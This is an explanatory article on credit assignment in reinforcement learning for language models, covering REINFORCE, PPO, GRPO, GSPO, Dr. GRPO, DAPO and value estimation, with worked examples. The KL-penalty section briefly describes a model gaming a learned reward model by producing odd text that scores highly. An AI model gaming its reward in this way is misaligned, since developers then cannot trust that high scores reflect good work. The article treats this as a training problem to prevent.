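# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models: token-level and sentence-level rewards, and proxy rewards for groups with no reward variance

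## Training a language model from one score per answer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate worked examples. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a scorer usually gives the complete answer a single number, and the training algorithm uses that number to adjust the model's parameters. A solution to an algebra problem may contain one line with the decisive idea, a dozen routine lines, and a mistake that later cancels out, but the algorithm receives only a 1 or a 0 for the whole solution. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of an answer contributed to its score.

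The credit assignment problem is older than language models, and research on games and robots produced many of the tools that people now try on text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences in 2022. The literature on credit assignment has grown quickly since. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that were designed mainly to divide the credit for an outcome among a model's actions.

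### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, the rule that picks actions, is the model itself, which gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary for every state. Yang and colleagues note that the next state is just the old text with one token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, whereas in most control problems the result of an action is also unpredictable. The reward is zero at every token except the last. Developers also commonly set the discount factor to 1, so late rewards count as much as early ones, whereas in other settings they count for less.

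This is more complicated for agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. The environment now responds to the model's actions, and parts of its state, such as the contents of an unopened file, stay hidden from the model. Zhang therefore treats a whole turn as the action, with the tokens inside the turn as a second layer of decisions.

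### Where the score comes from

Some scores come from a learned reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled by which one a person (or another model) preferred, and train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, a language model with a small extra layer that maps the network's internal state at the final token to one number for the whole answer.

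Other scores, called verifiable rewards, come from a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against unit tests. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts a learned judge with a program. The choice affects how often scores tie as well as the aims of training. A reward model gives continuous scores, so two answers rarely tie, but ties are common with a checker that returns 1 or 0.

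The two sources can also be combined. *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced the algorithm GRPO (described below), scored answers with a learned model whose training labels came from a rule that checked correctness. A third option is to prompt a general language model to judge answers.

### The policy gradient

Whatever its source, the score of an answer cannot be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters. A unit test, for example, only passes or fails, so it gives no gradient to propagate back through the text. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of answers. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $R(x,y)$ its score and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The aim is to raise the expected score $J(\theta)$, which is the average score over all the answers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities.

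The derivation needs two facts. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of the average into another average that sampling can estimate. And the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Together they give

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

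The algorithm samples an answer, scores it, and finds, for each token, the direction in parameter space that would make that token more likely at that point. It then moves the parameters in the sum of those directions, by an amount proportional to the score. This is the REINFORCE estimator, and most of the algorithms in use today are refinements of it. The credit assignment problem starts with $R$ being outside the sum in the formula, which gives every token in the answer the same multiplier, whether it was part of a key step in the argument or only restated the question.

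The answer can be treated as $T$ actions, one per token, or as a single action, as many implementations do. The choice makes no difference here because the log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### Baselines and advantages

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy in any one batch. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, a correct answer pushes up the probability of all its tokens and a wrong answer has no effect. If a reward model gives scores between 5 and 6, every sampled answer gets a large push upward, and only the small differences between these pushes separate good answers from bad ones.

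The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected score, and multiply by $R-b$. Answers that score above the baseline then become more likely, and answers that score below it become less likely. Subtracting $b$ often greatly reduces the noise in the gradient, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the action being judged. This is because token probabilities always sum to 1, so if every possible token gets the same multiplier, their contributions to the gradient cancel on average.

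The quantity that a good baseline approximates is the advantage. Let $V(s)$, the value of a state, be the score that the model can expect on average if it carries on from there. For text with no discounting, the advantage of a token is

$$A(s_t,y_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that token, zero until the end. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in half its attempts. It writes a first line that sets up the right equation, and from there it would succeed in 80% of attempts. That line has earned an advantage of +0.3. If it then drops a minus sign and its chances fall to 10%, the slip has an advantage of −0.7. Added up over the answer, the advantages come to the final score minus the chance of success at the start, because the terms in between cancel. The total credit is therefore fixed, and the open question is how it divides among the tokens.

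Nobody knows these values exactly. One substitute that takes little compute is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. This gives a fair baseline for the prompt but not for the intermediate states, so every token in an answer still gets the same number.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, was the usual algorithm when developers first trained chatbots on human preferences. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of experience, since plain policy gradients use a batch once and discard it. After the first step, though, the model is no longer the one that produced the data, and further steps can run away. PPO tracks the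 ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current model and its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time and a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its probability passes 0.12. The clip applies only to moves in the direction the advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and can bring it back. On seven robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no restraint.

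PPO also uses a value network, a second model that estimates $V$ at every token and so gives each token its own advantage. This takes a lot of memory and compute because, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains, the value network is typically about as large as the model being trained. It is also hard to train accurately at every token because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, keeps the clip and drops the value network. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives every token of answer $i$ the advantage

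$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four answers in a group have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, for the correct answer and −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, for each wrong answer. Every token in the correct answer receives +1.73. A wrong answer whose only error is in its last line receives −0.58 on every token, including the correct ones.

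*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the code calculates the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by 3 instead of 4, as statisticians do for a sample, gives +1.5 and −0.5. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage in that group is zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a single correct answer in a group of that size would get an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the 63 wrong ones about −0.13. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this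 as a trade-off, since a rare success on a hard question may be the example that should count for more.

The *DeepSeekMath* run also took only one gradient step per batch. On the first step for each batch, the ratio $\rho_t$ is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect, so GRPO in that form is close to REINFORCE with a group baseline and a rescaling. Zhang's survey cites the model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics can produce long chains of reasoning.

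### The KL penalty

A model trained to maximise a learned score can start producing odd text that the reward model scores highly. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for departing from it. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength.

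In PPO the charge goes into the reward. At each token the algorithm subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a token whose probability has doubled since the start costs about $0.69\beta$. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds to the loss a different estimate of the same divergence,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

which is never negative and comes to about $0.19\beta$ for the same token. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. The placement matters for credit. In PPO the penalty is part of the reward from which the algorithm computes each token's advantage, while in GRPO the advantage stays uniform across the answer and the penalty acts beside it.

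With verifiable rewards the penalty has become less common, and many projects that train reasoning models switch it off entirely.

### Units of credit and the length of answers

A method can score several units larger than a token but smaller than the whole response. A sentence is the easiest to find, since punctuation marks it. A reasoning step is one move in an argument, such as a line of a derivation, and may be shorter or longer than a sentence. A segment is any longer stretch of related text, such as everything from setting up an equation to solving it. For an agent, a turn is everything the model writes before the environment replies. The boundaries between these units are not strict. Zhang's taxonomy gives "one reasoning step" as an example of a segment, but puts steps and turns together at another level.

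Some papers use "sentence-level reward" to mean one score for the complete response, which Lambert's textbook calls "sequence-level". Literally, the phrase means a separate score for each sentence, which is a much finer signal. The safest way to tell which meaning applies is to count how many scores a ten-sentence answer would receive.

How much the choice of unit matters depends on the length of the answer. In figures Zhang collects from other papers, a solution to a grade-school problem from the GSM8K benchmark takes around 500 tokens. *DeepSeekMath*, which trained on such problems and on harder ones from the MATH benchmark, capped its answers at 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, where an agent repairs faults in real software projects, the average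 attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang puts the usual range for agents at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.

Much of the text in an agent's record comes from tools. *CriticSearch* (2025) trains a search agent with GRPO and masks out the search results, so the update uses only the agent's reasoning, queries and final answer.

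## What a single score teaches each token

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, regardless of the token's contribution. Models trained this way still learn to solve hard problems. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value network dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods assign credit from the full final score, without intermediate estimates.

The approach works because training averages over many answers. A filler phrase that has no effect on the outcome appears in both good and bad answers, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out in the long run. A step that makes success more likely appears more often in good answers, so its probability tends to rise. How long this takes depends on the length of the answers and on details of the loss function that give some tokens more weight than others.

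### Why the total can replace token rewards

Imagine that each token had a true reward of its own, $r_t$, and that the answer's score $R$ was the sum of these rewards. Write $S_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ for the direction in parameter space that makes token $t$ more likely. A trainer who knew the true rewards would multiply $S_t$ by the rewards from token $t$ onward, since a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. A trainer who knows only $R$ has to include the past rewards too. On average the two updates differ by

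$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{k<t} r_k\Big)S_t\Big].$$

This quantity is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Hold the text before token $t$ fixed. The past rewards are then a constant, and the average of $S_t$ over every token $v$ that the model might write next is

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)=\sum_v\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

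The product averages zero for each possible opening text, so it averages zero over all of them. The total score therefore gives the same expected gradient as the true token rewards would. The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem (2025) is this result for language models, and it covers both REINFORCE-style methods and methods with a value network, such as PPO.

The algebra is older than language models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it in the other direction, starting from the total score and dropping the past rewards from each token's multiplier.

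Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first earns a reward of 1, and the second is a coin flip between two synonyms that both earn 0. If one parameter controls the flip, $S_2$ is +0.5 when the model picks the first synonym and −0.5 when it picks the second. Training on the total reward multiplies both values by 1, so the parameter is equally likely to move up or down by the same amount, and the moves cancel on average. Training on the true token rewards would leave the parameter unchanged.

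The theorem assumes that the answer's score is the sum of its token rewards, that each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token, and that the answers come from the current model. The last condition fails as soon as an algorithm takes a second gradient step on the same batch. Group baselines also need a small adjustment, because GRPO's group mean includes the answer being scored. Liu and colleagues point out that this only multiplies the result of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out by $(G-1)/G$, or three quarters for a group of four.

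The theorem guarantees only that the expected gradient is correct for the score the checker gives, whether or not that score measures sound reasoning. If the checker tests only the final answer, a solution with two errors that cancel out gets a 1, and training makes both errors more likely. This problem is more likely in mathematics than in code, where a faulty line more often breaks the result.

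It also describes only the average and doesn't establish how many answers are needed to estimate that average well, so a method could be correct in expectation and still too noisy to use.

### How much noise the idle tokens add

In a simple example, an answer has $T$ tokens, each a fair coin flip with its own parameter, and only one token determines the score. The answer scores 1 if that token comes up heads and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0.5, the multiplier for every token is +0.5 if the answer is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong.

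The deciding token gets a noise-free signal, because the update to its parameter is 0.25 whether it comes up heads ($0.5\times0.5$) or tails ($(-0.5)\times(-0.5)$). Each of the other $T-1$ tokens gets +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, depending on whether its flip matches the score. These updates average to zero, but each has a variance of 1/16, so the typical size of the noise over the whole answer is $0.25\sqrt{T-1}$, compared with a signal of 0.25.

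When answers are 1,001 tokens long, the noise from one sample is about 32 times the signal. Averaging over 64 answers, as *DeepSeekMath* did for each question, reduces the noise to about four times the signal, and it takes 1,000 answers to make the two equal. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 23,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2025, and at that length the noise from 64 answers would be about 19 times the signal.

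Training can still succeed at these ratios because the signal accumulates faster than the noise. Over $N$ answers, the updates from the deciding token add up in proportion to $N$, while those from an idle token partly cancel and their sum grows only as about $\sqrt N$. After 10,000 answers, the deciding parameter has moved 100 times as far as a typical idle one. The idle parameters still drift at random, so the learning rate has to be low enough that the drift doesn't break the model.

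A baseline for the whole prompt halves the variance for each idle token, from 1/8 to 1/16. But the exact token advantages defined earlier would give idle tokens no update, because the chance of success is the same before and after each of them.

Real text produces less variance than a string of fair coin flips because predictable tokens add little. A token that the model was 99% sure to write adds only about 4% as much variance as a fair flip. Most of the noise comes from points where more than one token was likely, which is one reason some methods weight tokens by entropy.

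In a real model the tokens also share parameters, so their errors can reinforce one another. The variance of a sum over $T$ tokens has $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the length (Jang, 2026, *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*). In the same document, Jang withdraws an earlier podcast claim that treating each token as a separate action raises the variance.

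The variance grows at most quadratically in $T$. Before the score multiplies them, the gradients of two tokens in the same answer are uncorrelated, for the same reason that past rewards drop out. In the coin-flip case, the multiplier always has size 0.5, so the covariances stay at zero and the variance grows only in proportion to $T$, even if every token shares a single parameter. The variance grows faster only if the multiplier's size depends on how the tokens combine, for example when only a rare run of choices earns a reward.

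Jang also considers true token rewards, which would let the trainer leave past rewards out of each token's multiplier and so lower the variance. For example, if each coin flip earns its own reward of +0.5 or −0.5, training on the total gives a variance of $T(T-1)/16$ over the whole answer, and dropping past rewards halves it to $T(T-1)/32$. The remaining half comes from later rewards that the token did not cause, and removing it requires an estimate of the value at each point. Jang thinks laboratories stay with whole-answer scores because token rewards are hard to specify well, so they seldom get this reduction.

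### Whether one score carries enough information

In the coin-flip case, the noise clearly arises because the algorithm wastes information, not because one final score per answer contains too little to find the decisive token. Anyone who knows that a single token decides the outcome can find it by eliminating every position whose flips don't match the scores. Each answer eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, so 20 answers are nearly always enough to pick one position out of 1,001. The policy gradient needed 1,000 answers just to reduce its noise to the size of its signal.

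Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a related general result. They compare process supervision, where the data include a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where the data include only the total. They show that the difference in how much data the two need is at most polynomial in the number of steps $H$. Many people had assumed that outcome supervision needs far more data, and this belief helped to justify paying annotators to label individual reasoning steps.

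Their method turns outcome data into process data. It splits a fixed set of recorded attempts in half. On the first half, it fits a reward function for single steps by least squares, choosing the function whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and hands the result to any algorithm that expects them. For a policy $\pi$, the error in the estimated performance is at most of the order

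$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any combination of state and action more often than the policy that collected the data.

It is surprising that $C$ refers to single steps, because a fitted reward function could be 0.5 too high on one step and 0.5 too low on a later one, and still match every total in the data. The error would then show in the total for a different policy that took the first step without the second. Requiring the data to cover every complete route the new policy might take would guard against this, but that requirement can grow exponentially with $H$. Jia and colleagues avoid it by considering states where routes meet. If many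 routes pass through the same state, the data mix different beginnings with different endings, so an error in the beginnings that varied from route to route would show up in the totals.

A corridor of 20 rooms illustrates the difference. Each room has two doors that both lead to the next room. The recorded attempts choose doors at random, while the new policy always takes the left one. The new policy takes each left door twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so $C$ is 2. It takes the all-left route $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 times as often.

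Besides coverage, the theorem requires that the data be independent attempts by one policy and that the true reward function be among the candidates. Its basic form requires coverage of every policy the learner might output, but a more cautious algorithm needs coverage of only the best policy.

The coverage condition is the main obstacle to applying the result to language models. When the state is the complete text so far, different routes never meet, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then reduces to route coverage. If the corridor were a text of 20 binary choices, $C$ would be about a million at the last token. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, because step rewards have the same coverage problem, but both guarantees become too weak to be useful in practice. The amount of data in the bound also grows with $H^3$, which is 125 million for an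 answer of 500 tokens. Jia and colleagues leave removing such polynomial factors to future work.

They infer from their theorem that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms used with outcome scores. This is plausible for GRPO, which does not fit step rewards to the totals. But the theorem does not establish this, because it concerns fixed datasets and a reward function that the learner can identify, while GRPO samples new answers throughout training and uses each for only a few updates.

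Jia and colleagues also show that maximising the advantage function of any policy as the step reward leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. Rewarding each step by its value, without subtracting the value of the state before it, can lead to a worse policy.

### How dividing by length changes the weights

Every token in an answer gets the same weight, but that weight is smaller in longer answers because GRPO's loss averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over the group. In effect, each token in answer $i$ gets a multiplier of $A_i/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer. In the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the short one gets −0.0058 and each token in the long one gets −0.00058, a penalty ten times smaller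 even though both answers got the same reward.

Liu and colleagues identified this as a bias toward long wrong answers and short correct ones. The effect is easiest to see at a single decision. Suppose the model has already made a fatal mistake, and is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or ramble on to 1,000. Take the advantage of the wrong answer to be −1 in both cases. The parameter for stopping has $S_t=+0.5$ if the model stops and −0.5 if it goes on, so its expected update is

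$$\tfrac12\cdot(+0.5)\cdot\frac{-1}{100}+\tfrac12\cdot(-0.5)\cdot\frac{-1}{1000}=-0.00225.$$

If the answer is already wrong at this point, dividing by its length $|y|$ teaches the model to ramble, even though length doesn't affect the score. Without the division, the two terms would cancel exactly. They don't cancel here because the answer's length depends on the token being evaluated, so $1/|y|$ is not a constant that can be taken outside the average. If the answer were already correct, the signs would reverse and the model would learn to stop.

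DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, gave steadily longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect and check its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length in the loss function accounts for some of the growth. They also found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although PPO's formula for language models does not contain it. They guess that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

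Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of the length of each answer. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on problems from the MATH dataset with a reward of 1 or 0. Answers became longer under both algorithms as rewards rose. With GRPO they kept growing after rewards began to improve more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

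The experiment changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Length is the more likely cause, given the stopping example, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the scores of all answers to a question by the same factor. The experiment is evidence that the two changes together save tokens. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that result depends on their base model, prompt format and training questions as well as the loss.

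*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed a different correction in the same month. Its loss sums over all the tokens in a group and divides by their total number, so each token has the same weight whichever answer it belongs to. The researchers wanted long correct answers to count as much per token as short ones, so that the model could learn the reasoning patterns in them. They also saw that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the diluted penalty failed to suppress.

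Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every question, while DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which leaves some of the bias. Tokens count for more on questions with short answers, and each answer's length still slightly affects its own divisor. If the other 15 answers in a group of 16 total 15,000 tokens, lengthening a wrong answer from 100 tokens to 1,000 raises the divisor from 15,100 to 16,000. This reduces the penalty on each token by about 6%, compared with 90% under GRPO's formula.

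*DAPO* reports the AIME 2024 score as the researchers added each change in turn to a GRPO baseline, using Qwen2.5-32B. The score had risen from 30 to 41 before they changed the averaging. The new averaging raised it to 42, and a rule for discarding groups with identical scores then raised it to 50. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one point is about a third of a problem, too little to distinguish from luck in a single sequence of runs. The researchers value the new averaging mainly for steadier training and healthier growth in response length.

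Removing the division by length makes updates noisier. Long answers have more tokens that don't affect the score, so they add more noise, which the division reduced as a side effect. When every token has equal weight, a few very long answers can dominate an update.

### Correcting for stale answers, by token or by answer

The loss also weights tokens differently when an algorithm takes several gradient steps on one batch, because the answers then come from an older version of the model. GRPO corrects for this as PPO does, by multiplying each token's gradient by that token's ratio $\rho_t$, so two tokens with the same advantage can get different updates.

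The exact correction would use the ratio for the complete answer, which is the product of all its token ratios, but small changes compound in a long product. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the product would be about 21,000, and that one answer would outweigh the rest of the batch.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO's token ratios misuse importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to represent another and relies on averaging over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token for each position, so in their view the ratio adds noise and corrects nothing. The noise builds up over long answers, and clipping makes it worse. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reports training runs that collapsed and did not recover even after returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings. The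 ratios can also become large, because PPO-style clipping sets no upper limit on them when an answer has a negative advantage. A token in such an answer whose probability has tripled since sampling counts three times as much.

Their alternative, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

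If a four-token answer has ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, their product is 1.2 and its fourth root, $s_i$, is about 1.05, so GSPO multiplies every token's gradient by 1.05. GRPO would use the four separate ratios and, for a correct answer, clip the first. GSPO drops the whole answer from the update if $s_i$ has moved too far in the direction of the update. Taking the root keeps $s_i$ on the same scale for answers of any length, but $s_i$ is then no longer the exact correction.

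The clipping limits have to be tight because a ratio averaged over thousands of tokens stays very close to 1. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster for the same computation. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are mostly noise.

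GSPO earned higher training reward than GRPO and did better on mathematics and programming benchmarks in a test that used a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and four gradient updates per batch. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the many subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. After a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text were different, which changed individual token probabilities sharply. GRPO trained properly only with a workaround that reused the old choice of experts. GSPO didn't need the workaround, because the probability of the whole answer changes much less than that of any one token. This is strong evidence of a practical benefit for this type of model, though it comes from the method's developers and from a setting where token ratios are especially unstable.

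Later work has questioned the explanation for GSPO's results more than the results themselves. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on mathematics with two versions of GSPO, one that multiplied by the ratio and one that didn't. Both kept the clipping by answer. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO works because it discards answers whose ratios have drifted too far from 1. The paper calls the evidence preliminary, but the arithmetic also supports this explanation. With limits as tight as those of Zheng and colleagues, an answer that survives clipping will usually have a ratio within a fraction of a percent of 1, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing.

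*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) defends the token ratios on theoretical grounds. Write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$. The product over the answer is then

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

provided the $\delta_t$ are small enough for products of two or more of them to be negligible. Optimising with token ratios is therefore a first-order approximation to optimising with the exact ratio for the whole answer, and it is a good one while the new model stays close to the old. With 1,000 tokens and $\delta_t=0.0001$, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With $\delta_t=0.01$, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. On this account GRPO's ratios are sound for small updates and fail when the probabilities jump, as they do in a mixture of experts.

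The view that ratios should match the unit of reward persists despite this argument. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes combining token ratios with whole-answer rewards as a mismatch that can destabilise training. It also cites methods that shrink large ratios smoothly instead of cutting them off as PPO does, though most of these work on single tokens.

With one gradient step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO and GSPO give the same gradient. That gradient includes the division by answer length, so GSPO has the same bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on GSPO and aims to control how answer length changes during training.

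GSPO also makes credit coarser, because it removes the only difference in how GRPO treated the tokens of an answer. *HISPO* (2026) argues that GSPO is more stable but handles a long chain of reasoning as one block. *HISPO* instead uses segments derived from entropy, and *SSPO* (2025) works with units smaller than a sentence. Zheng and colleagues offer their own variant, GSPO-token, which keeps the ratio for the whole answer but accepts a different advantage for each token. When all the advantages in an answer are equal, it is numerically identical to GSPO, so it makes a difference only if another method supplies token-level advantages.

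## Estimating the value of each step from critics and resampled continuations

Most methods that assign different credit to different parts of an answer try to estimate each step's true advantage, which is the change it makes in the model's chance of success. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem about average speed, and on this attempt it writes four steps and gets the wrong answer.

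| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the distances correctly | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Divides by the wrong time | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Converts the units correctly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| States the wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The chance stays at 0.2 after the wrong division because the model corrects the mistake in a fifth of the possible continuations. The credits add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.5). A single score for the whole answer, with the same baseline, would give each of the four steps −0.5. The average update over many answers would still be correct, but the update from this answer would make the correct addition less likely.

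Credit in this sense differs from correctness. The unit conversion is correct and earns nothing. The last step only reports the result of the earlier work, but it earns −0.2 because it was the last chance to catch the error. The numbers are also specific to one model at one point in its training. A model that checked its work more often would be more likely to recover after the wrong division.

A training method has to estimate these chances because the text doesn't show them. It can train a network to predict them, or it can have the model finish the answer several times from a point partway through and count the successes.

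### Value networks and generalised advantage estimation

PPO takes the first route. A formula called generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which dates from 2015, turns the predictions of its value network, also called a critic, into advantages:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

When the discount $\gamma$ is 1, $\delta_t$ is the change in predicted value at token $t$ plus any reward there. If the predictions are right, $\delta_t$ equals the credit in the table. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the later changes the formula adds to token $t$'s credit.

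If each step of the example counts as a single token, the addition gets only its own +0.1 with $\lambda=0$. With $\lambda=1$ the sum equals $R-V(s_t)$, so the addition gets −0.5, because the sum includes the full effect of everything that went wrong afterwards. With $\lambda=0.5$ the addition gets $0.1-0.2+0-0.025=-0.125$.

Setting $\lambda$ above 0 helps because the critic's predictions can be wrong. If the critic predicts 0.3 after the addition instead of 0.6, then with $\lambda=0$ the correct addition gets −0.2 and the wrong division only −0.1. With $\lambda=1$ the prediction serves only as a baseline, so a bad critic makes the update noisier but leaves it correct on average. A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise from later steps but relies more on the critic.

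Critics' value estimates are often unreliable for language models. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, point out that each prompt is in effect a separate environment with its own distribution of answers, and that the critic sees only a few answers to each prompt (eight, for example). What it learns on one set of problems may not carry over to another. In the 2024 experiments behind VinePPO, a method that doesn't use a critic, value networks estimated the chance of success poorly on mathematical reasoning problems and barely beat random guessing when comparing alternative next steps.

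That last result most weakens the case for using critics to assign credit. A critic can learn that a problem is hard, which is enough for a useful baseline, but still be unable to rank two possible next lines.

### Finishing the answer again from the middle

A language model's state is the text so far, so a trainer can return to any point in an answer and sample what comes next. VinePPO uses this to replace the critic. It samples an answer and splits it into steps using simple rules, such as line breaks. At each boundary, it samples several new continuations from the current model, scores them with the same checker as the original answer, and uses the fraction that are correct as the value of that state. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it. The rest of the update is the same as in PPO. Because the continuations come from the model being trained, the value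 estimates are right on average, however few continuations are sampled.

Zhang's survey instead describes the method as working on single tokens and computing credit as $R-V$, which is GAE with $\lambda=1$. On the example, this gives −0.5, −0.6, −0.2 and −0.2, so the correct addition gets almost the same penalty as the wrong division. The account to follow is from Guo and colleagues, who built their own code on VinePPO's. They describe VinePPO as a method for steps and treat it as a special case of their framework, in which credit is the difference between consecutive values.

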